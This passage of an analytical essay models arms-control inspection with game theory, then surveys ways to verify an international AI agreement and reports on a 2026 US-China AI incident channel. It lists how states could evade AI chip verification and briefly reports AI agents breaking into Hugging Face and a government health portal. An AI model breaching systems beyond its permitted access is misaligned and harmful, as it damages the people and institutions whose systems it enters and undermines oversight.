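Even a willing target may prefer to stay closed. If he does so and is innocent, the striker attacks him by mistake with some probability m, and he expects w1 − (w1 − r1)·m. Opening is better when

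c < (w1 − r1)·m.

Better intelligence lowers the cutoff on the right-hand side, because an innocent target at less risk of a mistaken strike has less reason to bear the burden of proving his innocence. The results below are for the target who badly wants the weapon, with w1 = 0.15 and r1 = 0.1.

| | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of attack if innocent and closed | 84% | 50% | 9.5% | 0.9% |
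| Cutoff | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.0004 |
| Target with c = 0.015 | opens | opens | refuses | refuses |

For an accuracy of 0.8, Jelnov and colleagues print a cost cutoff of 0.333, but their own formula gives 0.025. The printed figure must be wrong because an innocent target can lose at most w1 − r1, which is 0.05 here, by staying closed. Their example still holds because its cost of 0.015 is below both numbers. The target in this example stops opening once accuracy passes about 0.84.

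In the example, nine in ten targets are unwilling to open to inspection. When the striker's intelligence has an accuracy of 0.8, these targets build 82 per cent of the time. The willing ones open and never build, so 74 per cent of all targets are building. A refusal therefore raises the striker's estimate that a target is building from 74 to 82 per cent before she consults her spies. The increase is small because most targets that refuse would have refused in any case. An unwilling target that is not building gains no protection from the openness of others, and its risk of attack is 50 per cent, the same as if no target could open.

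When accuracy rises to 0.9, the willing target starts refusing inspection, and everyone gains. His payoff rises from 0.135 to 0.145, and the striker's from 0.65 to 0.89. But she can no longer be certain about the one target in ten who used to prove his innocence. He may now build occasionally, and if he doesn't, she still attacks him 9.5 per cent of the time. A government that has just improved its satellites should therefore expect more refusals, and would be wrong to take each one as a sign of new hostility.

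This analysis assumes that opening to inspection protects the target from attack, which it did not at Osirak. If the striker attacks an open target anyway with probability z, the cutoff falls to (w1 − r1)·(m − z). With an accuracy of 0.8 and a z of 20 per cent, the cutoff is 0.015, and the target in the example no longer gains by opening. With an accuracy of 0.9, a z of 10 per cent is enough to leave the target worse off for opening, even if the inspection itself does it no harm.

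Inspection is more attractive when the striker suspects disruption. With the payoffs from Ma and colleagues and an accuracy of 0.9, increasing the disruption belief from 5 to 50 per cent raises the cutoff for an ordinary target from 0.022 to 0.042. Inspection also offers a way around the commitment trap, because inspectors can establish that a disrupter isn't building even though he cannot prove that he has scrapped his technology. They would have to keep returning, since a single visit cannot show whether he will be building next year.

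### Why a target might leak

A target unwilling to open up publicly could still help the striker privately. Jelnov and colleagues point out that both sides gain from accurate intelligence, so the target can benefit from helping to improve the striker's, for example by leaking. With the payoffs from Ma and colleagues and no disruption, raising the accuracy of her intelligence from 0.55 to 0.8 lifts the target's payoff from 0.32 to 0.57. He would do better by opening up only if his disutility from doing so were less than about 0.05.

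If Saddam Hussein feared mainly that his generals and Iran would learn that he had no weapons of mass destruction, he might have used a secret channel to reassure Washington, which was about to invade, without telling the others. But Washington might have passed the information on, and it had little reason to believe him.

The second difficulty is serious because, in the model, higher accuracy means that the striker sees more clearly whether or not the target is building. A target who leaks only while he isn't building has not raised the striker's accuracy. If he can forge the same reassuring documents later, she learns nothing from them, and if he can't, she can infer that he is building as soon as the leaks stop. To get the benefit that Jelnov and colleagues describe, he has to give up control of the source, perhaps by leaving foreign engineers on site or by tolerating a spy he has identified.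 This is the opposite of disrupting her intelligence, and he has the same temptation to reverse it once he starts to build.

As with any improvement in her intelligence, he can count on benefiting only if both of them know about it, and if her intelligence is poor, a small improvement can make building more common.

A leak is a mistake if the striker is one of Baliga and Sjöström's opportunists, who attack when they learn that a target is unarmed.

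### The trade-off between transparency and security

Jelnov and colleagues treat the harm from opening to inspection as a fixed trait of the target. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, derive it from what inspectors learn. An inspector who confirms that a base contains no forbidden weapons may also discover how to attack it. Inspection teams can include spies who recruit informants, plan coups or choose targets for an air strike.

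In this model, the target can try to arm in each of many periods, and the striker can respond at any time with war, sanctions or weapons of her own. Her intelligence sometimes misses an attempt to arm but never raises a false alarm. The two can instead agree that she will give him better terms in their other disputes as long as he stays unarmed.

Coe and Vaynman first ask when a deal works without inspectors. Let λ be the chance that one attempt at arming succeeds, τ the chance that the striker's spies detect an attempt that fails, and k the cost of an attempt. Let G be the target's gain from becoming armed, measured against his position if the deal collapsed, and R the most that the striker can offer him for complying. With δ again the weight on the next period, a deal is possible if

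δ·(λ + τ(1 − λ))·R ≥ δ·λ·G − k.

The left side is the reward he can expect to lose by cheating. He loses it if he succeeds, because everybody sees a success, or if he fails and she catches him. The right side is his expected gain from cheating. With δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.1, G = 5 and R = 2, the right side is 0.8, and the deal holds if her spies catch at least 31 per cent of failed attempts. If they catch only 10 per cent, he cheats, so the two need inspectors.

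Inspections make cheating easier to detect, but they also improve the striker's prospects in a war. If inspections reveal too much, the striker does better by breaking the deal and attacking, and the target, foreseeing this, refuses to admit inspectors. No agreement is possible when the least monitoring needed to deter the target from cheating exceeds the most it can safely allow. For example, if deterring the target requires catching 60 per cent of attempts to cheat, but inspections that catch more than 40 per cent reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile, no level of inspection works. If better-designed inspections were safe up to a detection rate of 70 per cent, any rate between 60 and 70 per cent would work.

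Both states face a commitment problem because neither the inspected state's promise not to arm nor its rival's promise to ignore what inspections reveal is credible. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

Their evidence comes from three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. In Iraq after 1991, they argue, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to organise his overthrow. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it had no other assurance that Germany would remain inferior. The most successful agreement of that period limited battleships and other capital ships, which spies could count without permission.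 During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers likewise covered weapons that each could monitor for itself, and both sides accepted inspections in the few cases where they judged the risk mild.

The battleship case is persuasive because the same governments, in the same period, managed to limit the weapons that spies could count but failed with most others. The Iraqi case is harder to judge, because Jelnov and colleagues attribute the same refusal to Saddam Hussein's fear of looking weak, and he may well have had both motives. The right remedy depends on the motive. Discreet inspections or a private leak will spare a target most of the humiliation he dreads, but if he fears that the striker will use the information against him, a private leak is as dangerous as a public inspection. It would also be circular to infer from a failed negotiation that the trade-off must have been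 severe. Coe and Vaynman rely on what negotiators wrote at the time to avoid this, though a government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons may find spying a convenient objection.

Others blame domestic politics for the rarity of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a treaty only because the other side refuses inspections intrusive enough to satisfy them. Vaynman gives politics a larger role in a 2026 book, arguing that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible. States that used to rely on an informal understanding then hedge with a lightly monitored treaty, while states that expected deception take a calculated risk on one with intensive verification.

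### Verifying an agreement on AI

An agreement to limit AI development would need its own inspectors to examine computing hardware, software and people. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey verification methods, assuming that governments run the major projects and will try hard to cheat. The table gives their assessment of the main methods and shows what each would expose under Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

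| Method | What it would show | What else it could expose | How a state could evade it | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Who owns how many AI chips | The size of the whole national effort | Smuggle chips, or make them in unmonitored factories | Needs an early start and wide cooperation |
| Inspecting data centres | Whether declared chips are still in place | The layout, power supply and defences of each site | Use undeclared sites | Possible now, if governments grant access |
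| Location checks on the chip | Roughly where each chip is | Little else | Extract the chip's secret key and fake its location | Needs new or modified chips that resist tampering |
| Limits on network connections | That a group of chips cannot join a large training run | Very little, since inspectors see no code | Use undeclared chips or hidden connections | Needs minor changes to existing equipment, and physical access |
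| Checks on what chips compute | Whether declared work is genuine | Code and data, if the security fails | Tamper with the checks, or use chips that nobody checks | One version might take under two years to design and test |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What a project is for and how it operates | Anything the person knows | Coach or frighten staff, or tell fewer people | Needs no new technology and has strong precedents |

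Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, because few factories make advanced chips and a hidden data centre may be hard to find. Distributed training also lets many small sites do the work of a large one. A country with 5,000 chips in each of several buildings might spread a forbidden training run across all of them, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small sites too.

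This approach is weaker if a country makes its own chips. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy under licence because it was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. Export controls can make chips easier to count by keeping them in a few countries, but they also encourage a rival to build factories that foreigners have no right to visit.

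A location check works by timing a chip's replies to signals from servers around the world. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip is near the server that sent the signal. The chip signs each reply with a secret key, but a state that extracts the key can make a chip in one country appear to be in another.

Limits on network connections look like the best answer to the trade-off, because an inspector needs to see only the cables and not the code. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but can send very little outside the group. The outside connection can carry a trained model's written answers but is far too slow for the updates that thousands of chips must share to train a model together.

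The same limit would do little against an intelligence recursion, the danger that most worries Hendrycks and Khoja. Thousands of AI systems doing research consist largely of trained models producing text, which the limit deliberately permits. They would still need large training runs to turn their ideas into a much stronger model, unless they found a way to do without them. Scher and Thiergart treat the size of a training run as a proxy for danger, and say that agreements may later have to cover how developers run and refine finished models.

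Checking what the chips compute would address the danger more directly, but it would be harder and riskier. One method is to rerun a sample of a laboratory's declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. Another is to put a secure processor beside each chip, in a casing that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work without revealing secrets to the inspectors. A state that doubts this has to consider that a flaw might give its rival the weights of its best model. Inspectors could also test a finished model inside protected hardware, but existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined government, and the tests are still crude.

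Most of the methods in the survey need years of research, but Scher and Thiergart think verification is feasible at short notice because inspectors with enough access can do without much of the technology. If Coe and Vaynman are right, access is probably the hardest substitute to get a government to accept. An inspector who can walk through a data centre learns where its transformers and cooling plant are, and under MAIM the inspector's government has announced that it may attack such places. The threat that Hendrycks and Khoja hope will persuade states to accept inspections therefore also gives them a stronger reason to refuse.

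The history of battleships suggests starting with what rivals can already see or can check without learning much else, such as chip factories, the largest data centres and network limits. This is close to MIRI's proposal to set limits at the hardware level. The comparison is imperfect because data centres, unlike single-purpose battleships, have many uses.

### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

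The United States and China have begun with a much more modest step. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 20 September 2026 Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that each government alert the other to AI incidents, and that chip export controls were not part of the talks. China's commerce ministry called an exchange in the same round of trade talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Within a week, after President Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which match almost word for word except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese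 one uses "AI".

Neither statement mentions inspections or limits. The channel would carry news of accidents, so it would not help a striker discover whether a rival is making a bid for dominance. It could reduce the misperceptions that make a crisis dangerous by letting a government explain that a runaway system caused an intrusion. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. In July, hundreds of agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

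A government's claim that an attack was an accident has limited value as evidence, because a government that had ordered the attack would also want to make it. Suppose that Chinese software shuts down American hospitals and Washington thinks it equally likely that the attack was deliberate or accidental. If Beijing would always report an accident when innocent and would do so four times out of five when guilty, the report lowers Washington's estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack only from 50 to 44 per cent. Technical records that a guilty government could fake one time in ten would instead lower it to 9 per cent. But such records might reveal how the software works and which weakness it found, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies even to a hotline. Triolo likewise expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

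He adds that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. By mid-November, they had published no threshold for sharing incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

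Bessent had told a New York audience on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This might be easier than sharing incident records, since sharing a testing method need not reveal how good a country's own models are.

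After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this promise, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anybody would monitor it. Monitoring would be exceptionally intrusive because an inspector would have to see inside a rival's command system to know whether an officer had made a decision or only approved a machine's. At the same summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

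There seems to have been no public report by early December that the channel was operating, or that the AI dialogue planned for November had taken place separately from the summit. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
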